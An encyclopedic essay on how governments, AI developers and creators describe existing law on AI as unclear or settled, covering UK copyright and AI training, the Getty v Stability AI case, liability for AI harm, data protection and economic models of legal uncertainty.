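# Claims that the law is unclear or settled in AI policy debates

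## What legal uncertainty is, and the law that applies to AI

The UK government's consultation paper *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that AI developers find British copyright law hard to navigate and that "this legal uncertainty is undermining investment". The Creative Rights in AI Coalition, which campaigns for authors, musicians, photographers and publishers, replied in its *Copyright and AI Mythbuster* (2025) that the law is "completely clear" and that a company needs the owners' permission to copy their works for commercial AI training.

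Both sides argued about what the rules for AI should be by describing the rules that already exist. Governments, companies and campaigners often argue this way. People call existing law unclear when they want new law or more time, and settled when they want somebody to obey it or want parliament to leave it alone. Legislators act on these descriptions, so it matters whether they are accurate, and their accuracy may differ between copyright, liability for harm and data protection.

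Legal uncertainty exists when a well-advised person cannot predict with confidence how the law would treat an act. A founder who is confused about a clear rule because they have never asked a lawyer does not face legal uncertainty. A lawsuit does not prove that the law is uncertain either, because one side may have a hopeless case. Confidence is also a matter of degree. A client whose lawyer puts their chances at 95 per cent faces ordinary business risk, while a client whose chances are put at 55 per cent faces legal uncertainty.

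The definition also applies to one particular act at a time, and training an AI model involves several. Developers gather very large quantities of text, images or sound, convert them into a form a computer can process, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts that material well. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers these steps. Downloading a dataset of creative works in the UK makes copies, which infringe copyright unless the developer has a licence or an exception applies. Developers often compress images into numerical summaries before training on them, and the report calls it "a matter of debate" whether those summaries still contain the artist's expression. A lawyer can therefore be fairly sure whether the download is lawful but quite unsure about the summary, so "is AI training lawful in the UK?" is too broad a question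 to have one answer.

### Four situations that people call unclear

An open question is a point of law that no binding court ruling or clear statute has yet answered. One arose when Getty Images, a picture library, sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. In November 2025 the High Court ruled on whether a trained model could itself be an "infringing copy" of the photographs used to train it, which no British court had considered before. The judge held that a model could be an infringing copy in principle, but that this one was not, because there was no evidence that it contained Getty's works. Getty won permission to appeal on the ground that the point was "novel and important", according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Why Getty's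 appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* that the case had reached the Court of Appeal.

Law can also be called unclear when it is fairly predictable but unfavourable to the person complaining. The British think tank Onward, in *Permission to Learn*, blamed "legal uncertainty" for sending developers to countries "with more permissive laws", such as the United States, Japan and Singapore. But a permissive law can still be uncertain. American copyright law on AI is, if anything, harder to predict than British law, and by March 2026 rights holders had reportedly brought more than 70 copyright cases there. By contrast, the law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *A masterclass in can-kicking*, took the British position to be that copying for commercial training "will continue to require a licence". A developer that prefers an unsettled American rule to a fairly settled British one probably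 wants better legal odds, or cheaper energy and more computing power, which also affect the choice. Some developers dispute the law firm's reading, so it is open to argument whether British law is unfavourable to them or uncertain.

An enforcement gap exists when a right is clear but hard to use, for example because evidence is hidden or the act took place abroad. Getty, for example, originally claimed that Stability AI infringed its copyright by copying photographs to train the model. It dropped the claim shortly before closing submissions, after accepting that there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Individual creators often cannot even find out whether a developer used their work. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigned for disclosure rules, said that "what you cannot see you cannot enforce", as quoted in BCLP's *AI and Copyright*.

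Finally, rules may differ between countries, so a company operating in several of them calls the law unclear even where each country's rule is fairly clear. For example, a developer that copies public web pages to train a commercial model needs licences in Britain. In the EU it may copy pages it can lawfully access unless the owners have reserved their rights. Singapore allows copying for computational analysis, commercial or not. National rules also change. Australia announced in October 2025 that it would not introduce an exception for this kind of copying, and a year later IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) described a leaked plan to introduce one.

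These problems need different remedies. A ruling or a statute can answer an open legal question, but it does little for a photographer who cannot find out whether a developer copied her pictures. She needs disclosure, and perhaps a cheaper court. Companies working across borders need governments to agree with one another. Unfavourable law requires a political decision about who should bear a cost, and calling that decision a clarification understates its significance.

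### Copyright

Copyright arises automatically when someone creates an original work, and it gives the owner control over certain acts, especially copying. It protects the way an author expresses something, but not facts or ideas, so a journalist may report the same events as another journalist in her own words. Under the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a person infringes copyright by copying all or a substantial part of a work, in any medium, without permission. Permission usually takes the form of a licence.

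Anyone without a licence needs an exception, and developers in Britain have pointed to two. One covers text and data mining, which means copying works to analyse them automatically, but only for non-commercial research by people with lawful access to the works. The other covers temporary copies that are transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technological process, have no independent economic significance, and exist solely to enable a lawful use. The Coalition says Parliament meant the temporary-copies exception for web browsing, where a computer has to copy a page to show it.

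The EU has a broader exception, which lets companies mine works for commercial purposes unless the owner has opted out by reserving the rights. The United States has no specific rule for data mining. Its courts apply fair use, a defence that allows some unlicensed copying, and weigh four factors in each case: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original.

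Copyright is also territorial. The law that applies is that of the country where the copying happens, regardless of where the author lives or the company has its head office. If a developer copies a Scottish novelist's book in a data centre in Virginia, American law applies. Large AI firms told the British government that they train their main models abroad, usually in the United States. UK law can still apply to people who import or deal in infringing copies, so the outcome of Getty's remaining claim matters to others too.

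### Liability for harm

Liability law determines who pays when something goes wrong. If a hospital uses AI software to read breast scans and the software misses a tumour, the patient might sue the hospital for relying on the software or the developer for testing it badly. To succeed in negligence, she has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her injury. She therefore has to show what a careful hospital or developer would have done, and that it would have made a difference.

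Under product liability law, such as the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, the producer of a defective product must compensate people it injures, subject to a few defences, even if the producer took every reasonable precaution. A product is defective when it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. Parliament passed the Act with physical goods in mind, and lawyers dispute how far it covers software supplied online. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software, and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. In the United States, both kinds of claim rest mostly on state law, so the answer can differ from state to state.

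The outcome of an AI case can then depend on the burden of proof, the rule for which side must prove a disputed fact. The burden normally lies on the person suing, who in an English civil case must show that her version is more likely than not. The patient may be unable to establish why the model gave one answer and not another, while the developer holds the test records. She may face an enforcement gap even if every rule in the case is clear. It is closer to an open question whether a company that only hosts other people's models is liable for the harm they cause. *Copyright and AI* (2025), from CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, argues that there is "no clear liability regime" for such intermediaries, and gives the model-sharing site Hugging Face as an example.

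### Data protection

Data protection law governs information about identifiable people. In the EU the main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK kept its own version after leaving. Anyone who collects, stores or uses personal data needs a lawful ground for doing so. The EU regulation lists six:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
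- the protection of somebody's life
- a public task
- legitimate interests

Web pages gathered for AI training contain many names, opinions and biographical details, and developers can't realistically ask everyone mentioned for consent, so the most important legal ground for training is legitimate interests. It permits the use of personal data without consent, but the developer must identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and, in a balancing test, weigh that interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned, taking into account whether they would have expected such a use. People may object afterwards. Sensitive information, such as data about health or political opinions, requires a further justification.

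Data protection law differs from copyright law in ways that matter for claims about uncertainty. A company must be able to show that it complies with data protection law, so it has more to prove than it would in a copyright suit. The GDPR also covers businesses outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, so a developer cannot escape it just by moving its servers abroad.

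Fair use, reasonable care and legitimate interests are standards, which a court or regulator applies to the facts of each case. Legislators and judges use standards because they cannot foresee every situation, and they accept less predictable outcomes in exchange. A company may therefore be right that it cannot predict the result of a balancing test, but this alone does not show that anything is wrong with the law.

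### What people conclude from clear or unclear law

Speakers in these debates have four common ways of getting from a description of the law to a recommendation. The examples come from the British copyright dispute.

| Move | Reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear, so legislate | Court cases will take too long, so parliament should write the answer | UK government, December 2024 |
| Unclear, so wait | Court cases and markets are still developing, and a statute passed now may fix the wrong answer | UK government, March 2026 |
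| Clear, so enforce | The rule exists, and owners lack the means to use it | Creative Rights in AI Coalition |
| Clear, so add nothing | The rule exists and licensing already works under it, so reform would only unsettle matters | Creative businesses that backed the "do nothing" option in the consultation |

Within fifteen months, the government cited legal uncertainty first as a reason to reform the law and then as a reason to wait. In 2024 ministers did not believe that waiting for litigation would give the two industries certainty in time, "or, potentially, at all". In 2026 they proposed to monitor the litigation and hold off reform until they were confident it would work. No British court had decided in between whether unlicensed training infringes copyright. But most respondents to the consultation had rejected the government's preferred option, and officials now described their evidence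 on the economic effects as limited and uncertain.

Opposing sides can both call the law clear. Some AI developers maintain that existing copyright exceptions already allow them to train in the UK, which would let them argue that Parliament need not act. Some publishers also argue that Parliament need not act, but because they think the exceptions do not allow this training.

### Strategic claims

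A strategic claim is a statement about the state of the law, true or false, that someone makes for its effect on policy. Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, argues that choosing a narrative is a form of governance because it makes some responses seem natural and others naive. Her examples are broader narratives, such as the comparison of US–Chinese rivalry over AI to the Cold War, but the argument also applies to the narrower claim that the law has not kept up. Motives are hard to observe, but a few tests help identify strategic claims.

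One test is whether a speaker says the same thing in court and in Parliament, though it is easy to compare statements about different points by mistake. InPublishing's *Coalition issues warning* lists Getty Images as a member of the Creative Rights in AI Coalition and carries the Coalition's statement that there is "no 'uncertainty'" in the UK's rules on text and data mining. Getty then sought an appeal on a point it called novel. The two positions are consistent, because the Coalition was talking about commercial copying without a licence and the appeal concerns whether a model can be an infringing copy. The same test applies to developers who defend their training as lawful and also tell Parliament that the law is uncertain. The Lords committee inferred from developers' calls for a new exception that they do not think existing exceptions clearly cover them. That seems right, but a firm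 that thinks it would probably win a lawsuit can still honestly want to avoid one.

Another test is whether the claim serves the speaker's interest. In the British dispute it mostly does: copyright owners call the law clear and technology companies call it uncertain. Claims that don't fit this pattern deserve more weight. Responsible AI UK, a university research programme, said in its consultation response that the copyright framework is "not clear or user-friendly", but it opposed the opt-out that the government was then proposing as a solution. It thought the opt-out struck a poor balance for creators who object to the use of their work (RAi UK 2025). Academics have interests too, but this position served neither side.

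Probably the most useful test is whether the proposed remedy would remove the doubt or change who wins. Any definite rule reduces uncertainty, including one that the speaker would hate. Pinsent Masons reported that the government said in 2024 that requiring licences in every case would also "provide legal certainty", though it would likely make the UK less competitive. A company whose only complaint was uncertainty should be able to accept that option. If it will accept only a rule that permits unlicensed training, it objects to the content of the law. The Lords committee read the developers' campaign this way, as an attempt to lower their litigation risk by weakening copyright. Some remedies change who wins but still leave doubt. The EU adopted its opt-out exception in 2019, and British officials noted in 2026 that several aspects of it remain unclear. The same test applies to the demand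 for transparency about training data. Transparency would leave the rules on copying as they are but make them easier for owners to use, so it too would change who wins.

A claim that fails these tests may be strategic, but it can still be true. When ministers said it was disputed how copyright law applies to AI training, no British court had ruled on the point, and the statement also supported the reform they preferred. The Coalition's reading of the research exception protects its members' licensing income, but it also matches the statute, which limits the exception to non-commercial research.

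## The view that the law is unclear and should be rewritten

Developers, ministers and injured people have all asked for new law on the ground that existing law leaves them in doubt. Four things have to be true for that request to be a good one:

1. Existing law gives no predictable answer.
2. The doubt deters useful activity.
3. Courts are too slow to supply the answer, or can supply only part of it.
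4. A statute would supply a better one.

UK ministers made a similar argument about copyright in 2024. Its claims are separate, so someone may agree that the law is unclear and that the uncertainty is expensive, but still expect a judge to resolve it sooner than Parliament would.

### The idea that law lags behind technology

Lawyers complained that the law had fallen behind railways, and later computers, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the internet. This complaint is now called the pacing problem. The technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front explained the term in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) as the notion that innovation is "increasingly outpacing the ability of laws and regulations to keep up".

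Friedman (2001), in *Does Technology Require New Law?*, distinguished three ways new technology can affect the law. It can change the cost of breaking or enforcing a rule, as digital copying did for copyright. It can change the facts that justified a rule, or make a legal concept meaningless. Under an old English rule, for example, a landowner owned all the air above his field, which made sense until people began to fly. In 1815 a court dealt with the problem without a new statute. It refused to treat a board overhanging a garden as a trespass, because a balloonist would then be trespassing in every field he crossed.

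The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, objected that people who want the law to keep up rarely define what that would mean. Most inventions require no change in the law. Killing somebody with a new device, for example, is still murder. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) she added that describing law and technology as in a race wrongly assumes that each has a measurable level of progress. She instead identified four separate problems: a new activity may need a law of its own, existing rules may apply to it uncertainly, they may cover too much or too little, or they may rest on a premise that is no longer true.

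The claim that the law has not kept up with AI can mean that the law is unclear or that the speaker wants different rules. A British developer who wants the exception for non-commercial research extended to companies can truthfully make this claim about copyright, even if the exception is clear.

### Whether existing law has an answer

Technology sometimes creates real doubt about what the law is. In 1955 an English court had to decide when a contract began if one side accepted it by telex, a system for sending typed messages over a wire. An acceptance by telephone took effect when the other side received it, while an acceptance by post took effect when it was posted. A telex was instant, like a call, but written, like a letter. The court chose the telephone rule, but Bennett Moses points out that before the decision most lawyers would have correctly advised that the law was unclear. IVF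 created similar doubt about the meaning of "mother", because one woman could supply the egg and another give birth.

The doubt about how the law applies to AI is clearest when nobody could have predicted the harm. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, argue that courts generally limit liability to foreseeable harm, while some machine-learning systems act in ways that are legally unforeseeable. For example, a bank might want to sue the supplier of an automated lending system that unlawfully discriminates against customers. If the fault was unforeseeable, they think nobody can say how a court would respond.

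Sceptics answer that a new object does not need a new law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes mocked a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law of churns. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group under the Master of the Rolls, one of England's most senior judges, takes a similar view of AI. The law firm Mishcon de Reya explained in *AI and liability* (2026) that the group's draft statement on liability was meant to reassure readers that there was less uncertainty than they might think. According to the Law Gazette, the group considers the common law, which judges develop case by case, well suited to claims about chatbots and self-driving cars.

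An expert statement does not bind a court, though, and Mishcon de Reya expects significant questions to remain until judges rule. The taskforce also warned of gaps where a claimant cannot prove what caused the harm. Erdélyi and Erdélyi say that only certain machine-learning systems raise the problem they describe. The law is probably unclear for some AI cases but clear enough for many others.

### How doubt changes what people do

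The Law Commission (2025), which advises on law reform in England and Wales, wrote that legal uncertainty can stop a project from getting insurance and therefore from starting. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, expect fair use in the United States to have a similar chilling effect, particularly on risk-averse technology firms and creators.

The economic theory is less one-sided, because doubt about the law can make people either too careful or not careful enough. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, used the example of a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. Running more trains increases the railway's income but also causes more fires. The law requires reasonable care, and the railway does not know how many trains a court would think reasonable.

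As a made-up example, suppose that fires cost the neighbours £10m a year on average, and that the railway has a 50 per cent chance of losing in court and paying for all of them. One more daily train would earn it £200,000, add £200,000 to the expected damage and raise its chance of losing to 54 per cent. Society as a whole would neither gain nor lose from the train. But the railway's expected bill would rise from £5m to about £5.5m, mostly because the extra four percentage points of risk apply to the whole £10m. So it does not run the train, and it probably cancels others that earn more than the damage they do.

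Suppose that the neighbours sue only one time in ten. The expected bill starts at £500,000, and the extra train adds about £50,000. The railway runs the train and keeps adding more, even when the added trains do more damage than they earn.

In Calfee and Craswell's notation, x is the amount of risky activity, B(x) is what the railway earns from it, L(x) is the expected damage and F(x) is its chance of having to pay. The railway maximises B(x) − F(x)L(x). At the level of activity that would be best for everyone taken together, its incentive to do a little more is

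[1 − F(x)]L′(x) − F′(x)L(x)

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which the damage and the chance of paying rise with activity. The expression before the minus sign is the share of the extra damage that the railway expects to escape paying for. The expression after it is the extra chance of paying for everything. If the total is positive the railway does too much, and if it is negative the railway does too little. Weak enforcement lowers both F and F′, which pushes the total up.

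The result also depends on what a losing defendant pays. If defendants pay only for damage that lawful behaviour would have prevented, barely crossing the line costs them almost nothing, and doubt about the law can only make them less careful. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, gives the example of a cricket ground where a ten-foot fence is the sensible height, but courts wrongly demand eleven. If a ball flies over at twenty feet and hits somebody, an eleven-foot fence would not have stopped it, so the club should owe nothing for that injury. The club will owe something for injuries from balls that pass between ten and eleven feet, but because ten feet is the sensible height, those injuries cost less than the extra foot of fence. The club therefore builds to ten feet, however much extra height the courts demand. Schwartz suspects that courts follow this rule where they can tell which injuries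 would have happened anyway, and otherwise make the loser pay for all of them.

There is little evidence on how real companies behave. Schwartz complained in 1998 that nobody had measured how often courts make such errors or how people react to them. Hoeppner and Lyhs later tested the theory in a laboratory experiment, *Behavior Under Vague Standards* (2016), in which participants chose a level of activity without knowing exactly where the legal limit would fall. Participants were too cautious when there was a little uncertainty and not cautious enough when there was more. The theory allows for both results, but choosing a point on a scale in a laboratory is weak evidence of how a board would decide whether to train a model.

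Legal uncertainty can also cost a company money without changing its behaviour much. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov observe that regulators and claimants usually pursue the worst breaches first. A company that turns out to have complied by a wide margin gains nothing from the margin, while one that turns out to have broken the law badly is more likely to face a penalty. Vaguer law makes both outcomes more common, so the company loses on average. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they cite an accounting firm's survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions, in which three quarters said they would pay higher taxes in return for clearer rules on tax planning. The businesses didn't have to act on their answers, but the survey does suggest that companies can want clarity for its own sake.

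In their model, companies can also gain from unclear law. If a company needs advance permission from a cautious regulator, who approves only proposals that easily meet the legal standard, vaguer law makes the regulator more likely to read the standard as lenient.

### An invented example

The figures here are also invented. A company wants to train a model in Britain on works it has no licence to copy. The project would earn £10m. Its lawyers see a 30 per cent chance that a court would hold the training unlawful, which would cost the company £40m. The expected loss of £12m exceeds the £10m, so a company that goes by average outcomes abandons the project.

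This assumes that somebody is certain to sue. If owners sue only one violator in ten, the expected loss falls to £1.2m and the company goes ahead, expecting to make £8.8m, even though the law is as unclear as before.

Suppose next that the company could train in a country that permits such copying, for an extra £2m. It would then make £8m however a British court ruled. It would move if it thought the chance of a lawsuit was above one in six, and otherwise stay. Either way, legal doubt would cost it no more than £2m on average.

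A small company may not have this option. Suppose its project is a tenth of the size, with £1m to earn and £4m at stake. The cost of finding a foreign data centre and paying lawyers and staff to manage the move does not shrink in proportion. If that still comes to £2m, the company loses money by moving.

| Choice | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Train in Britain, owners always sue | −£2m | −£0.2m |
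| Train in Britain, owners sue one violator in ten | £8.8m | £0.88m |
| Train abroad | £8m | −£1m |
| Give up | £0 | £0 |

So if owners always sue, the large company trains abroad and the small one gives up. Doubt mostly affects who trains models, and where.

Abandoning the project may also be the right result. If the training would cost authors and photographers £15m in lost income, society is better off without the project, and the harm comes from weak enforcement. Also, not all companies decide based on averages. Even if only one violator in ten is sued, a company still faces a 3 per cent chance of a £40m bill, which an insurer might refuse to cover.

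A parliament could respond to weak enforcement by raising the penalty. If only one violator in ten has to pay, the traditional advice is to multiply damages by ten, which would bring the expected loss back to £12m and stop the project again. Calfee and Craswell show that this multiplier is too high where losing defendants pay for all the damage, because fear of crossing an uncertain line already makes people more cautious.

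Bennett Moses accepts that early legislation makes sense where doubt would hold back a new industry, but she thinks such problems are "often exaggerated". Companies can resolve many doubts by contract, and the company in the example could buy licences. Dai and colleagues summarise the usual answer, that an AI company can hardly negotiate with millions of individual creators, especially when it is unclear who owns what. This seems right for photographs and posts from across the web, but it is less convincing for the catalogues of large publishers and picture libraries, where one contract can cover many works.

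### Courts and parliaments

Supporters of legislation say that lawsuits take years and decide very little. Dai and colleagues describe two American rulings from 2025. One judge held that Anthropic's copying of books for training was fair use for books it had bought but not for books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Another judge held, on very similar facts, that Meta's use of pirated books was fair use, but said the plaintiffs might have won with better evidence. A developer reading both rulings would learn little about whether its own training is lawful.

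Courts have built-in limits too. Bennett Moses notes that judges consider one dispute at a time, which may be an unusual one, and rely on the facts the parties choose to present. People outside the case have little chance to be heard. When a judge changes the common law, the change applies to what the parties did before they could have known about it. A parliament can commission economic analysis, write exceptions and transitional rules together, and legislate only for the future.

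She doubts, however, that parliaments are faster. She argues that a question that comes up often enough to do serious economic damage will reach a court almost as soon as a bill could pass. The British experience with copyright has so far supported neither side, because Getty dropped its claim about training before the judge could rule on it, and ministers put off legislation.

Parliaments also hear more from organised groups than from the general public. Bennett Moses gives the example of online defamation. Before anyone suffers harm, each member of the public runs only a small risk, so few of them lobby for a remedy. Internet providers expect to host defamatory material sooner or later, are organised, and have technical experts to send to hearings. In court, by contrast, the victim and the provider both have a lot to lose, and both hire lawyers. The same imbalance in lobbying probably affects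 laws on AI injuries, since future victims do not know who they are. It matters less in copyright, where publishers, record companies and authors' groups lobby as hard as developers do.

A statute that is fair when passed can become outdated as technology changes. If a statute made drivers of horse-drawn carriages liable for hitting pedestrians, judges could not apply it to cars, though they could extend a common-law rule with the same purpose. In the United States, the Audio Home Recording Act imposed royalties on digital audio recorders to compensate copyright owners, but it became almost irrelevant once people copied music on ordinary computers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, arguing that laws written for particular technologies entrench incumbents and are brittle, and that the common law's general rules work better.

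Better drafting can remove only some of the uncertainty. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses draws on the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's argument that no definition can anticipate everything. If a finch spontaneously exploded, for example, we would be unsure what to call it. Lawmakers can reduce the doubts they foresee, such as whether a bicycle is a "vehicle", but they cannot do much about inventions that nobody has imagined. Broader wording would stay useful for longer, but it would bring back some of the doubt.

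Bennett Moses herself offers a good reply to the charge of rigidity. If the troublesome rule is already in a statute, its wording limits judges, so amending it sacrifices no flexibility. British copyright exceptions and the Consumer Protection Act are statutory, whereas judges developed the law of negligence. The case for legislating is therefore stronger for the data mining exception, or for whether software counts as a product, than for the meaning of reasonable care.

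A statute could compensate people harmed by AI while leaving the question of who is liable largely unresolved. Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose compensation funds, paid for at least partly by the AI industry, for people who would struggle to win in court because the harm was unforeseeable or the case would be too expensive. Victims would get money quickly, and companies would face more predictable costs.

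### The same argument for opposite aims

AI developers say that unclear law stops them from training models, and they want an exception that permits it. People harmed by AI say that unclear law stops them from getting compensation, and they want claims to be easier to win. The Law Commission made both points when it said that a project that cannot get insurance may never start, and that if it goes ahead uninsured and injures someone, the victim may get no help. The European Commission also appealed to both groups when it proposed AI liability rules in 2022.

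The argument that law lags behind technology can also favour people bringing claims. The law firm Freshfields quotes the Law Commission's view that British product liability law "has not kept pace", particularly with digital technology. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act. According to Senator Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, the Act would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims over them. The Center for Humane Technology supports the bill in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*, arguing that consumers currently have "no clear path to accountability". Another supporter, whom the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes in *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, welcomed it because it "confirms"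 that victims can seek justice. If the bill only confirms a right that victims already have, their difficulty may be in enforcing it.

Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, observes that arguments for legal certainty are rarely neutral about who gains, and are often "window dressing" for disputes over who gets what. A statute requiring the company with the £10m project to buy a £5m licence would remove the doubt just as well as one permitting the training, but it would give half the money to the owners.

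If owners always sue and the company cannot train abroad, it should welcome either statute, because at present it gives up and earns nothing. Baker and Raskolnikov have such companies in mind when they write that large corporations will accept less advantageous rules as long as the rules are clear. But if owners rarely sue, or the company can train abroad for £2m, it already expects to make at least £8m and would benefit only from the statute that permits the training.

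## The view that the law is clear and should be enforced

Musicians, authors and publishers told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that British copyright law is "absolutely clear" about AI training. The Independent Society of Musicians said the problem was "not the law's scope, but the lack of effective enforcement". American regulators have said the same about discrimination and fraud law. People who hold this view argue that general rules apply to a new technology as soon as someone uses it, and that a rule can be clear even when companies dispute it. They think victims mostly need information and someone willing to act on their complaints.

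### Old rules and new facts

Laws usually regulate what people do without specifying the tools they use. A lender that refuses loans because of race breaks American law whether a clerk or a computer program rejects the applicant. Copyright is similarly broad. Hayleigh Bosher, who teaches intellectual property law at Brunel University, told the committee that the owner's exclusive right extends to "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent reproduction by any means", so it hardly matters how a developer makes the copy.

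Almost every existing law applies to AI, but this does not show that the law is clear, because it is easier to show that a rule applies than to show what it requires. A speed limit applies to a self-driving car, and the manufacturer knows exactly how to comply. The duty to take reasonable care also applies, but nobody can say as confidently how careful the software has to be.

A fierce dispute does not show that the law is unclear, since a company may fight a hopeless case to gain time or in the hope that the other side will give up. Eleonora Rosati, a professor of intellectual property law at Stockholm University, said in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) that every legal rule depends on the facts. People will always be able to argue, for example, about whether a use of a work is non-commercial. She wanted legislators to have evidence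 that a framework has failed before they replace it, and was not sure that anyone had shown this for Britain's research exception. But she also said that the exception was untested, so there is little evidence that it works either.

New York City's law on AI hiring tools has gone largely unenforced. Since July 2023 it has required employers to audit these tools for bias. According to the National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026), the city department in charge received two complaints in two years. State auditors then checked 32 employers' websites and found at least 17 possible breaches that the department had missed. The city already had an AI law, so another one would not have helped much.

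Copyright owners have similar trouble finding out what happened. Some try to get models to reproduce their work, which takes time and often fails. Suing is expensive, and the Copyright Licensing Agency, which sells licences for authors and publishers, told the committee that Britain lacks statutory damages. In America, these let owners claim a sum within a set range without proving what they lost. If a British photographer won the £500 she would have charged for a licence, but spent £3,000 on lawyers that she could not recover, she would be £2,500 worse off.

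Better enforcement in Britain would not address everything campaigners complain about. Alina Trapova, a law lecturer at University College London, pointed out that British courts may have no jurisdiction over training done abroad. People who say the law only needs enforcing often want a new disclosure statute too.

### Does asking for an exception concede that there is none?

Technology companies have campaigned for Parliament to create a broad exception for commercial text and data mining. In March 2026 the committee inferred that these companies presumably do not think existing exceptions clearly cover commercial training, because if they did, they would not need a new one.

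Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all asked the committee for an exception. The trade body techUK still supported the opt-out model after ministers had stopped preferring it, while the Startup Coalition, which lobbies for young technology companies, wanted a broader exception. All of these proposals would permit commercial training.

Some witnesses nearly conceded the point outright. In the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) from 9 December, Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition said that university researchers who want to commercialise their work are "currently prevented" from doing so, because the existing exception covers only non-commercial use. Matthew Sinclair of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, said that an exception is "understood to be needed" because developers make copies during training. These remarks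 are better evidence of the industry's views than the inference is, because they do not require guessing at motives.

The weaker premise is that a company confident in the existing exceptions would not need a new one. A company can expect to win in court and still want a new exception, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Take the company from the earlier example, with a project that would earn £10m and a £40m bill if a court held the training unlawful, and assume again that owners are certain to sue. If its lawyers put the chance of losing at 5 per cent, the expected bill is £2m, so it goes ahead and expects to make £8m. An exception would still be worth £2m to it. If its lawyers put the chance at 30 per cent, it abandons the project, and an exception would be worth the full £10m. The company would lobby for the exception in either case, so an outsider who saw only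 the lobbying could not tell how strong its legal case was.

Witnesses described the exception as something like insurance. Antony Walker of techUK said it would make training "more reliable and predictable from a legal perspective". In the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026), Guy Gadney, who runs the British storytelling software company Charismatic.ai, said he had yet to see the clarity he needed for conversations with investors. He was probably not just asking for free material, since he also thought that anyone who uses another person's copyright material commercially has a moral duty to pay for it.

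A weaker form of the inference still holds, because the committee wrote only that companies do not regard their training as "clearly" covered. Google's differing behavior in two countries gives this weaker form some support. Complete Music Update's *Google says AI training is definitely fair use* (2026) reported that Google insists training is lawful in the United States while pressing Britain to change its law. If Google only wanted insurance against small risks, it might also be expected to ask Congress for an exception. The comparison doesn't prove much, though, because Congress could respond with a worse law.

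The inference also leaves out the industry's main legal argument. Many companies say they do not need an exception, because training is not the kind of copying that copyright regulates. Sinclair compared it to a person learning from what they read, which has never led to a copyright claim. Google (2025) told a House of Commons committee that training is a "non-expressive" use, meaning that the developer takes patterns from a work and not the author's expression. It complained that British law does not make the status of such uses clear. A company that believes this can accept that no exception covers training and still consider its training lawful.

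The Lords committee rejected the comparison with learning, but it needed separate arguments to do so. Sinclair also made the comparison harder to defend by accepting that developers make copies. He argued that these copies are not expressive and that developers generally do not share them publicly. That argument may persuade a court, but the comparison with learning does not settle the legal question.

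Bosher drew a stronger conclusion than the committee did, arguing that the government would not have considered a new exception if an existing one already authorised training. But ministers may legislate because they are unsure what the law is, and uncertainty was the reason they gave in 2024. A judge might also rule for developers even if every minister and AI company expected them to lose. The committee accepted in the same passage that interpreting the law is a matter for the courts.

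The same reasoning would also suggest that copyright owners secretly think the law is against them. Baroness Kidron's amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill were meant to reinforce the application of existing copyright law to AI models, which would be unnecessary for somebody certain that the law already applied. Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers told the committee that owners worry about a court ruling against them and entrenching large-scale infringement. But it would be unfair to infer from this that the campaigners doubt their own legal position, because they had good reasons to want more protection and to avoid the risk of a bad ruling. So did the developers.

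### The American agencies' joint statement

In April 2023 the heads of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and Justice Department's Civil Rights Division pledged to enforce existing law against discrimination by computer systems. In *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues wrote that existing legal powers apply to such systems "just as they apply to other practices". FTC chair Lina Khan said there is "no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

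Some of Chopra and colleagues' examples were clear answers to specific questions. American lenders have to give people reasons when they turn them down. The CFPB had advised in 2022 that a lender is not excused because its model is too complex to explain, and it is hard to see how a statute that requires reasons could mean anything else. The Justice Department had told a federal court that fair housing law applies to software that screens tenants. Chopra and colleagues also acknowledged that sometimes even the developer does not understand how a system works, which makes it harder for anyone to know whether it is fair.

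A note at the end said that the document had no immediate and direct legal effect and created no new rights or obligations, which it would not have needed to do if the four officials were right about existing law.

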